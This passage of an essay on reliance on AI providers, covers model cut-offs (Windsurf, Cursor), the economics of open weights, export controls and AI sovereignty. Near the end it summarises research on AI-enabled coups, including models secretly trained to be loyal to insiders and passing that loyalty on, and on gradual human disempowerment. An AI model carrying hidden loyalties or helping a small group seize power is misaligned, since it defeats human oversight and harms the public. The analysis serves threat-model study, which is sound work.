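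OpenAI's customers faced a mild form of this problem in December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given six months' notice and that versions fine-tuned on customers' own data would stop working the same day. Moving from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement would raise the price of a million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output. Customers could try a cheaper OpenAI model instead, but those who had fine-tuned the old models lost what they had spent on doing so.

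The figure of 75 depends on what the firm can do during the talks. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that income during a dispute affects a bargain differently from an offer that a party can take only by leaving the talks for good. If the firm can run its own model during the talks, it loses less from delay, and the split above is reasonable. But if its fallback is a two-year contract with another supplier, also worth 50, threatening to sign it gains the firm nothing, because the provider is already offering 50. Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested both rules on volunteers in 1989, and for fallbacks of this kind, the rule that they add nothing predicted the results better. An owned model that already works is therefore a stronger bargaining asset than an equally good deal with a rival.

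Many customers, including the translator's law firm in Lyon, pay the list price without bargaining. A fallback lets such a firm leave if the price rises too far, but the provider will notice only if many other customers can leave too.

### Windsurf and Cursor

In 2025 Anthropic used its control over Claude in a dispute with a customer, Windsurf, whose programming tool let developers choose among AI models. Many of them chose Claude. That spring the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute.

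Windsurf had released its own SWE-1 models a few weeks earlier, but they did not replace Claude for many of its users. Windsurf looked for Claude capacity at other hosts and asked some customers to use their own Anthropic accounts. In July the OpenAI purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive in a deal worth about $2.4 billion, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. Claude returned to Windsurf soon afterwards, which suggests that the prospect of OpenAI owning Windsurf mattered a good deal to Anthropic.

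A year later OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, a rival of Windsurf, for a similar reason. Elon Musk's SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models, and on 14 August 2026 it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that 76 days was the most notice the contract provided. Cursor would also get no future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

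OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained its own models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). But OpenAI also sold Codex, a competing coding tool, and the consultancy IDC concluded in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a way to compete. OpenAI could have withdrawn its models for both reasons.

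Cursor was better prepared than Windsurf. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had an interest in making the loss look small, and past traffic is weak evidence of how many users would have left to get Astra. But Cursor had substitutes, and Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, though it could withdraw that offer as it had withdrawn Claude from Windsurf. Grok 4.5 was a safer substitute. The AI arm of SpaceX had trained it alongside Cursor and offered it on all of Cursor's plans, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. The takeover caused the dispute, but it also gave Cursor a model that OpenAI could not withdraw.

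Developers who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor could connect their own OpenAI accounts, but this would not have worked for autocomplete, background agents and several other features (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026). European law offered Cursor little help, because the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider stops serving them (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

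OpenAI extended its November deadline for cutting off Cursor, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. SpaceX had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

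The outcome fits the bargaining theory, since the party with an owned fallback ended up with more than it had before the dispute. But it is weak evidence, because nobody outside the two companies knows what SpaceX paid or promised. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. If the second guess is right, SpaceX's data centres may have helped it as much as Grok did.

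### Who earns money from a free model

Owning a fallback can lower a holder's bill even if everyone else has the same one. But to make money from an asset, the holder needs one that buyers can't easily get elsewhere, and anyone can get the weights of a published model.

Suppose customers will pay up to $10 for a million tokens from an open-weight model, and it costs a hosting company $4 to rent the chips that produce them. Any other company can offer the same model, so competition pushes the price towards $4 and customers keep the remaining $6. If chips are scarce, the hosts bid against each other for them, and the rent could rise to nearly $10. The chip owners would then collect nearly all of the $6. In both cases, the weights bring in no income of their own.

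David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits often go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and service. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and the scanner's inventor won a Nobel Prize. But General Electric already sold and serviced equipment in American hospitals, and it overtook EMI within a few years.

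Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, resembles General Electric. It had built its coding model on Moonshot's free Kimi K2.5 and resold access to other companies' models. Although Anysphere did not own the leading models its customers used, SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for it. The price covered Cursor's software, staff and data on how programmers work as well as its customers, so nobody can say how much was for the customers alone. But Moonshot's weights were also free to Anysphere's competitors, so the weights can't explain much of the difference in value between Anysphere and those competitors.

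Owners of compute are also earning a great deal. Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm $150 million a month from July 2026 to the end of 2029 for chips in its Colossus 2 data centre (Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026)). Over the full 42 months that comes to

42 × $150 million = $6.3 billion.

After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Reflection could lose its means of making the next release, even though its existing releases may be permanent. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Clubic. SpaceX therefore earns money from the chips its competitors use, whichever of them builds the best model.

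These payments are revenue, and SpaceX has to buy chips and electricity out of them. Nvidia's accounts show more clearly who kept the profit, at least in the early years of the boom. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent more cash than it took in during the first half of 2025. Those figures are old for this industry, and the chip shortage may not last. If supply caught up with demand, chip makers would lose some of this income to their customers, or to whoever owned the next scarce resource, perhaps power stations or sites with a grid connection.

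Secret weights can still earn money while they are better than any public ones, though open models have lately caught up within several months. Some developers publish their weights but keep part of the exclusivity through the licence. Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement to sell Kimi K3, which may be one reason why most hosts matched Moonshot's price at launch. That price, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, is higher than the $2 and $10 that OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Sol, whose weights are secret. The comparison is rough because the models need different numbers of tokens for the same task, but publishing the weights doesn't guarantee a low price.

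Most holders don't sell AI, and competition can take away their gains too. If open models cut the cost of translating a contract from €100 to €20 for every law firm in Lyon, the firms will probably have to lower their fees, and their clients will get much of the saving. A firm with long-standing clients, or a well-tested collection of past translations that nobody else can use, will keep more of the saving.

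### Why firms give weights away

A company that makes its money from something other than models may gain from making models cheap. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in a 2002 essay that smart companies try to drive down the price of whatever their customers need alongside their product. People who pay less for a model can spend more on chips, so Nvidia has a good reason to publish models.

Meta had an advertising business to protect. When Mark Zuckerberg defended the company's open releases in July 2024, he wrote that selling access to models was not its business. He also complained about the limits Apple had placed on Meta's apps, and did not want to depend on a competitor for AI in the same way. By giving Llama away, Meta reduced what rivals could charge for similar models and encouraged outside programmers to improve the tools Meta used.

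A latecomer may publish its model's weights because few people would pay for the model otherwise. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry until it released R1. Publishing the weights brought it users, free testing and attention from possible recruits. Customers could also try the model on their own machines, which matters to a bank or ministry that doesn't want to send its data to China. Cloud companies such as Alibaba can hope that people who like a free model will rent computers from them to run it.

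These motives can disappear once a company's models are good enough for customers to rent, because the company then gives up more income by publishing the next one. Alibaba has kept its latest flagship Qwen model private. A holder who relies on new open releases needs some developer to keep making more money from chips, advertising or cloud services than from the model.

### If AI replaces most work

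Machines have historically been of little use without people to operate them, and workers with good tools produce more and can usually earn more. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), considered what would happen if machines could also do the worker's job. Wages could not then stay far above the cost of a machine that does the same work. If an AI agent did an hour of bookkeeping for $2 of computing, bookkeepers would have to accept something close to $2 or find other work, unless customers wanted a person. The income would go to owners of the machines and of whatever else remained scarce, such as land.

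Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, developed this into a forecast about inequality. Philip Trammell is an economist and Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast about AI and history. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when labour becomes relatively more expensive. In a standard model with constant σ,

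capital income / labour income = A × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where A is a constant. If σ is below 1, adding machines lowers their earnings so much that capital's share of income falls. If σ is above 1, the share rises. The table starts from a capital share of one third.

| Growth in capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 11% | 33% | 50% |
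| 16 times | 3% | 33% | 67% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |

Trammell and Patel accept that σ has been below 1 in the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect AI and robotics to change this, because a robot can use a hammer itself, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit the use of tools. Robots would remain useful as their numbers grew, and the share of income paid to their owners would approach 100%.

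Ownership of capital is much more concentrated than income. About 42% of Americans own no shares, and private companies have grown from 8% to 19% of US corporate capital since 2000. Small investors usually can't buy into these companies. Trammell and Patel expect rich people to keep saving more and earning higher returns, so that their lead grows with each generation. They conclude that a highly progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be essentially the only way to stop this.

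Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It would do so only if people had no advantage in any task, or if capital kept growing without limit compared with labour. Such growth requires new machines to always earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, mainly because better hardware replaces it. If savers also want 3%, each new machine has to return 33% a year, however many already exist. Otherwise investment stops adding to the stock of machines, perhaps when capital's share is 70% or 80%.

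This is a good objection to the claim that labor's share of income must fall to zero, but it offers workers limited comfort, since a fall from two thirds to a quarter would still be enormous. A 33% hurdle is also less decisive than it seems, because Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times today's.

The same 30% matters to anyone who hopes to live off chips that nobody can take away. After five years of losing value at that rate, the Johor company's 1,000 H100s would be worth

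0.7^5 ≈ 17%

of what they were worth at the start, even though, by the earlier estimates of wear, between 62% and 86% of them would still work. The company could keep its capability and lose most of the income from it. To maintain its share of a growing industry, it would have to keep buying chips, which again requires suppliers willing to sell them. A person with a good open model on a laptop has even less to live on. The model may save them money, but if the income goes to owners of compute, one laptop earns almost none of it.

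Albrecht also doubts that a tax on capital would help workers while they still earn wages. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5% after tax. If the government takes half the return, they will fund only machines that earn at least 10%. Firms install fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall. International coordination stops owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from spending their money instead of saving it. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth, but still think it worthwhile if one wants to limit inequality. Albrecht's point about wages matters less as the economy approaches full automation, because fewer people would be earning wages.

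Other economists expect people to keep working, some for lower pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which workers whom AI can replace move into tasks it does not do, and their pay falls. This result depends partly on the assumption that developing AI takes labour, which becomes harder to defend as AI does more of that work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates AI software from the computers and robots it runs on, and considers a tax on each. It estimates that either tax would reduce inequality in the short run if the government shared the revenue equally among everyone, but would increase it if the revenue went to subsidising AI. The distinction between software and hardware matters for open models because free weights reduce what software owners can charge but may increase what the owners of the computers earn.

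Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a more basic objection. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume that AI does everything while today's property laws survive. He also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour. That comparison is weaker if AI can learn the new jobs too. The point about property is harder to answer, because shares in an AI company have value only as long as a state enforces shareholders' rights, and people who have lost their wages may put pressure on that state.

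Poor countries might have the most to lose. Since the mid-twentieth century, many of them have grown quickly by combining imported machines with plentiful cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could end this advantage. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines no longer need many workers, countries' incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Raw materials would help only a little, since natural resources earn about 5% of global income. A government that has saved copies of every open model would still need money and a willing seller to get the machines to run them.

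## Power between states

A country that can afford AI chips can still lose access to them if another government orders the sellers to stop. Few governments have this kind of power over the rest of the world. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) traced it to the shape of the networks that carry money, goods and information.

### Hubs

Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to join whoever already has the most connections. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the New York bank that became Citibank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries relied on it, and a bank that left would have struggled to deal with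 the others.

A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. To do either, the government needs physical or legal control over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator obey. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments have to act together. The power is weak where users can easily bypass a hub, as in the oil market, which has many sellers and no single point of control.

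When Farrell and Newman wrote, the US government could make American internet companies hand over foreigners' data, but it lacked suitable laws to make them cut foreigners off. In June 2026 it used export law to make Anthropic do roughly that to users of Claude Fable 5. The legal basis was doubtful, but Anthropic obeyed within hours.

The table applies these conditions to AI. The entries are judgements.

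| What a foreign country relies on | Main hubs | Can the US cut it off? | Can the US watch its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Nvidia, TSMC (Taiwan), ASML (Netherlands) | Yes, but it needs allies' help to control chip-making machines | Partly, through sales records and tracking |
| Chips already installed | None | Not directly, but it can stop repairs and replacements | Partly, if the chips report their location |
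| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Yes, within days | Yes, with a legal order |
| Hosted models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes, within hours | Yes, if the provider keeps the requests |
| Saved open weights | None | Hardly | Hardly |

Discussions of a "kill switch" tend to overlook that using a hosted model can also expose a state's data. A trade ministry that asks a hosted model to improve its negotiating plan sends the plan to the provider's servers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can require American companies to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad, so using a data centre in Frankfurt does not fully protect the ministry. Running a saved model on its own machines protects the ministry against both exposure and being cut off by the provider.

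### Two cut-offs in 2025

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The sanctions barred American companies from providing him with technology services. Violations could bring a fine of $1 million and twenty years in prison, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

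In a statement that month, Microsoft (2025) said it had never suspended its services to the ICC, and had been in touch with the Court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". The two claims are compatible, since an organisation can keep its contract while one employee loses his account. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026), but Microsoft later called this testimony inaccurate. Khan lost his account because of an order from a government that does not recognise the Court's authority over its citizens, whether Microsoft or the ICC disconnected him.

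The United States sanctioned ten more of the Court's judges and prosecutors during 2025. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told JusticeInfo that the prosecutor's office had slowed for the first few months while staff worked out what the sanctions allowed, but that its investigations had not stopped. He expected sanctions on the whole Court to "bring things to a halt". The Court relies on American companies for much of its work, including the system that stores its electronic evidence. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company. Months later it was still using Microsoft products as well.

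The other cut-off resulted from sanctions that the European Union imposed on 18 July 2025 on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, which owns about 8% of India's refining capacity. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian provider Rediff for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported.

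Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025). The outage lasted less than two weeks. Microsoft said it was still discussing "service continuity" with the EU (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). Microsoft did not publicly explain why it had suspended the services.

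Nayara's experience suggests that a hub can answer to more than one government. Microsoft is American, but it does business in Europe and India, so European sanctions and an Indian court could put opposing pressure on it. A customer in a country with a large market and a fast court has some protection that a customer in a small country lacks.

Neither cut-off achieved much. The Court carried on with its investigations, and Nayara got its email back. But both moved work to other suppliers, which fits Farrell and Newman's argument that targets of this power try to leave the network or build another. They wrote that the United States would lose most if its allies did so, because allies are the ones able to build serious alternatives.

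### Europe after the Fable 5 suspension

Five days after the US government's order to Anthropic, Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held a workshop on AI sovereignty. The memo that followed, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, reports that people abroad reacted mainly to the American "kill switch" and much less to the danger the model might pose.

In June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to American models. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, signed the declaration in Washington. He mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and models, but did not get even an informal one. Reiners (2026) recounts these talks in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published by the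 Center for European Policy Analysis in October, and adds that the EU and Canada were looking to bargain together and explore alternatives to American AI.

European companies had begun to hedge well before June 2026. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia had agreed to build a "sovereign" AI cloud in Germany, and in one survey 60% of British industry leaders said they were concerned about relying on American cloud services, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The German cloud would be in Europe and have a European operator, but it would run on American chips.

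Reiners thinks European fears of a cut-off are overblown. He says the White House responded hastily to a reported jailbreak and used the order because it was the only legal tool available. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it would not start by damaging America's most profitable companies. He still proposes that Washington guarantee access, because the fear pushes Europeans towards Chinese open-weight models.

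This is a sensible reading of Washington's motives, but a customer loses access to a model even when the cutoff is accidental. A guarantee also depends on the government that gives it. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he reserved the right to revisit the decision, and a later administration could withdraw a promise to Europe just as easily. The Stanford memo suggests giving countries assured access to leading models in return for safety and security commitments. It warns that many governments do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust they will look for leverage of their own.

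Suppliers have also offered reassurance. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts, and that its Azure Local product could run some kinds of work while disconnected "over a period of time". A lawsuit may come too late to prevent an interruption, as Anthropic's customers found. Disconnected operation is a better safeguard if it can last long enough.

Europe would have less to fear from a broken promise if its own operators already held spare chips and a copy of a leading model that they could restart without outside help. American developers would probably resist handing over the weights.

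### Where the machines are

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute, divides control over AI compute into three levels that governments often confuse: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The paper covers nine large public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the world market.

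By ITPro's account, these companies had 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large linked data centres. Of those, 132 had AI chips:

| Location | Cloud regions with AI chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 20% |
| United States | 26 | 20% |
| China | 22 | 17% |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 43% |

The 132 regions were in 33 countries, nine of which had only hardware suited to running models, not training them. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. In an earlier census, published in 2024, the same researchers called countries that can train models the "Compute North", those that can mainly run them the "Compute South", and those with no meaningful AI compute the "Compute Desert". *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises this division.

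The EU seems to do well in the table, but the table counts a region with 1,000 chips the same as one with 100,000. Epoch AI weighted large computing clusters by performance in 2025 and found about 75% of the total in the United States and 15% in China. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be explained by missing data. American companies also own many of the regions in Europe. If a country needs both a data centre and a domestic owner to qualify, only the United States, China and a few European countries do. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, regardless of who owns the data centre.

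The census left out small local cloud companies and private clusters, such as those governments and AI developers build for themselves. Some countries outside the 33 therefore have more computing capacity than the census shows.

### Three national programmes

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong and weak versions of AI sovereignty. A country has the strong version if all its data, compute, talent and energy for AI come from domestic sources, and the weak version if trusted allies control some of them. Most countries have so far accepted the weak version by using Nvidia's chips or China's open models.

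Frazier's distinction is based on where a technology comes from, which is a poor guide to whether it can be taken away. China cannot recall a Chinese model stored on a Swiss disk, whereas users of a Swiss model hosted on an American cloud could lose access to it in an afternoon.

**Switzerland** comes close to owning a whole working system. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and published the weights, the code and the means of rebuilding the training data. Switzerland can therefore repair, retrain and run Apertus without anyone's permission for as long as the chips last.

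The Swiss model is much smaller than the leading ones. The team trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

about a third of Epoch's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. New chips are the weak point. The short-lived American AI Diffusion rule would have let 18 countries buy chips almost freely and capped sales to most others, including Switzerland. A country that spends on its own models has to plan for another such list.

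In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to build national AI models. It helped them get chips and data, and required them to train the models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in the part of its model that processes images. The government objected to the weights' origin. Naver said it had used them for compatibility and had built the core of the model itself. Alibaba could not have taken the weights back, but a country may still want to know how to make such components so that it can build later versions itself.

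The same programme relies heavily on American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 of them to the South Korean government and companies. But Nvidia also depends on South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips. A long American embargo on South Korea would therefore damage Nvidia's production, which gives South Korea leverage that Switzerland lacks.

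**The United Arab Emirates** has quickly bought substantial AI capability. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. The university has since trained its own base model. G42 is also building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate, and needed American export licences for the Nvidia chips. G42 had earlier agreed, under pressure from Washington, to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The Emirates will have far more computing power on their territory than Switzerland, but American companies and officials will have more say over what happens to it.

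### How much a state should own

The ICC, Nayara and Fable 5 cases support the view that states need AI capability that no foreigner can switch off. They are good evidence for owning a fallback but weak evidence for building a domestic chip industry, which would matter only in a cut-off lasting years. In each case, a government's decision cut people in other countries off from a service they relied on, but the interruption was short or narrow. Nayara's lasted less than two weeks and Fable 5's less than three, and the United States had sanctioned 11 people at the Court by the end of 2025. A ministry with an open model saved on its own machines could have kept much of its AI work going during a similar gap. The closest precedent for a cut-off lasting years is the American chip controls on China since 2022, which target a rival rather than an ally.

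Critics reply that duplication wastes money. The Stanford memo finds a large gap between countries' plans for sovereign AI and their ability to carry them out, because many projects lack clear funding or technical skill. Hawkins and colleagues note that data centres also use land, water and electricity. Milward argued that countries gain most from putting a technology to work quickly, whoever invented it. Microsoft would benefit if governments believed this, because it sells the technology, but the cost of idle machines supports his argument.

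Frazier's main worry is that if everyone pursues the strong version, governments will favour military uses, cooperate less and so create the hostile rivals they feared. He prefers agreements under which countries share AI technology by default and must justify withholding it. His argument is mostly a forecast, and so far the evidence on alliances is mixed. The EU joined Pax Silica in the same month as the Fable 5 suspension, so the dispute did not stop it from cooperating, but the EU also began talking to Canada about alternatives.

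Critics have better evidence that independence from one country can mean dependence on another. Reiners warned on 13 October 2026 that Europeans might find Chinese open models irresistible, and three days later China proposed export controls on the largest of them. Still, a French ministry that has saved a copy of the Chinese model Kimi K3 depends on China only for the next model, while renting an American model would make it depend on the United States every day. Choosing the Chinese model over the American one is worthwhile if the ministry can accept using an ageing model.

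Others argue that mutual dependence makes owning AI capability less necessary, because a government that cuts others off will suffer too. A dispute over chip-design software provides some evidence. In May 2025 the US government told the three leading suppliers to stop selling it to China, which was holding back rare earths that American manufacturers needed. By early July both governments had backed down and made a deal, and the United States had lifted the restriction.

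Farrell and Newman doubt that states usually depend on each other so equally. Hubs are concentrated in a few rich countries, and a state that has none can be cut off without being able to retaliate. Before the First World War, Britain was at the centre of the world's trade and communications, and it planned extensively to use that position against its enemies' economies, despite its close trade with them. More recently, Milward told MPs that the United States had too much to lose from cutting off an ally that buys its technology, and the committee's chair replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland.

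Europe's experience is also discouraging. The EU had leverage because every maker of advanced chips needs ASML's machines and Washington wanted the EU to join Pax Silica. It obtained an informal assurance that it would not have to copy American export controls, but nothing on access to chips or models. It may have used its leverage to protect ASML. The Stanford memo adds that a country may be able to threaten to withhold supplies only once, because the other side will then look for another supplier. South Korea could probably make Washington hesitate by threatening to withhold memory chips, but an embargo would encourage Nvidia to buy more from Micron, an American competitor.

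A country without a hub, a large market or much money can still save copies of open models, but it needs computers to run them. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that such countries pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to build everything themselves. Several West African states could share one data centre, for example, and use hosted models for most of their work. But the host country's government could cut off the others, so two sites in different countries would be safer, if each could run all the members' most important work.

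## Power within a state

A government that makes its AI safe from foreign interference may also make it safe from its own citizens. If a ministry has its own chips, saved weights and power supply, other governments have trouble switching its AI off, and so do strikers, protesters and reluctant officials. Several writers fear that AI held this securely could free rulers from the people they rule. Their argument has four premises:

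1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse to cooperate, so a ruler can lose power.
3. AI can do their work.
4. Nobody else can withdraw AI that a ruler holds securely.

If all four are true, AI weakens one of the oldest checks on rulers.

### Why rulers need other people

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and gets the rest from the people he oppresses. They could bring him down without a fight if they stopped serving him. La Boétie explained that they seldom do because five or six people close to the tyrant profit from his rule, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more owe their posts to the six hundred.

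The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed this idea into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that all the sources of a ruler's power, including money, skilled labour and the ability to punish, require somebody's obedience. Rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920 and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but he gave up within a week, after workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank refused him money.

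Refusal works only if enough people join in. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the orders. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded. Citizens can therefore revoke political power, but their attempts often fail.

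Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is more precise about whose refusal matters. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, S people in all. The winning coalition is the W people whose support the ruler actually needs. Suppose a rival promises to divide the state's budget, B, among W supporters of his own. Each would get B/W, but a person who defects to him has only a W/S chance of being among those he finally picks. Defecting is therefore worth

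(B / W) × (W / S) = B / S.

The ruler must pay each of the W supporters at least that much, and can keep the rest:

B − W × (B / S) = B × (1 − W / S).

In a selectorate of one million, a ruler who needs 100,000 supporters keeps 90% of the budget, and one who needs only 1,000 keeps 99.9%. This simplified calculation leaves out future payments and public goods. In the full theory, rulers with large coalitions spend more on things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts, because bribing each supporter would cost too much. If AI let a ruler do without most officers and administrators, the coalition would shrink, and the theory predicts that everyone outside it would be worse off.

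In a democracy, however, W is large because the law makes holding office depend on votes. AI does not change the law, but the law also depends on people who can refuse orders. One reason a president who loses an election leaves office is that officials and soldiers would stop obeying a president who stayed.

### Three versions of the argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers the fastest route to power within a state, a coup. Coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. People inside an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to them, and those models might pass that loyalty on to later systems they help build, including military ones. A small group could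 also keep the most capable AI to itself and use many copies to plan, hack and design weapons.

Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none of them does is

0.95^50 ≈ 8%.

Fifty copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so the plotters would face something closer to a single 5% risk. But if the model refused, they would lose all fifty at once.

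*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of power that nobody plans. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company or ministry may have good reason to replace some people with AI, but together these decisions erode human influence. The effects can reinforce each other, for example if companies that profit from AI lobby for laws that speed up its use. None of this requires a single transformative advance in AI. Even rulers may lose control, because a government that ignored its AI systems' advice would fall behind its rivals.

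*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is weak because employers and governments would still need most people's labour in the early years, so people could use strikes and votes to slow the change. They might not do so in time, since each step would look small.

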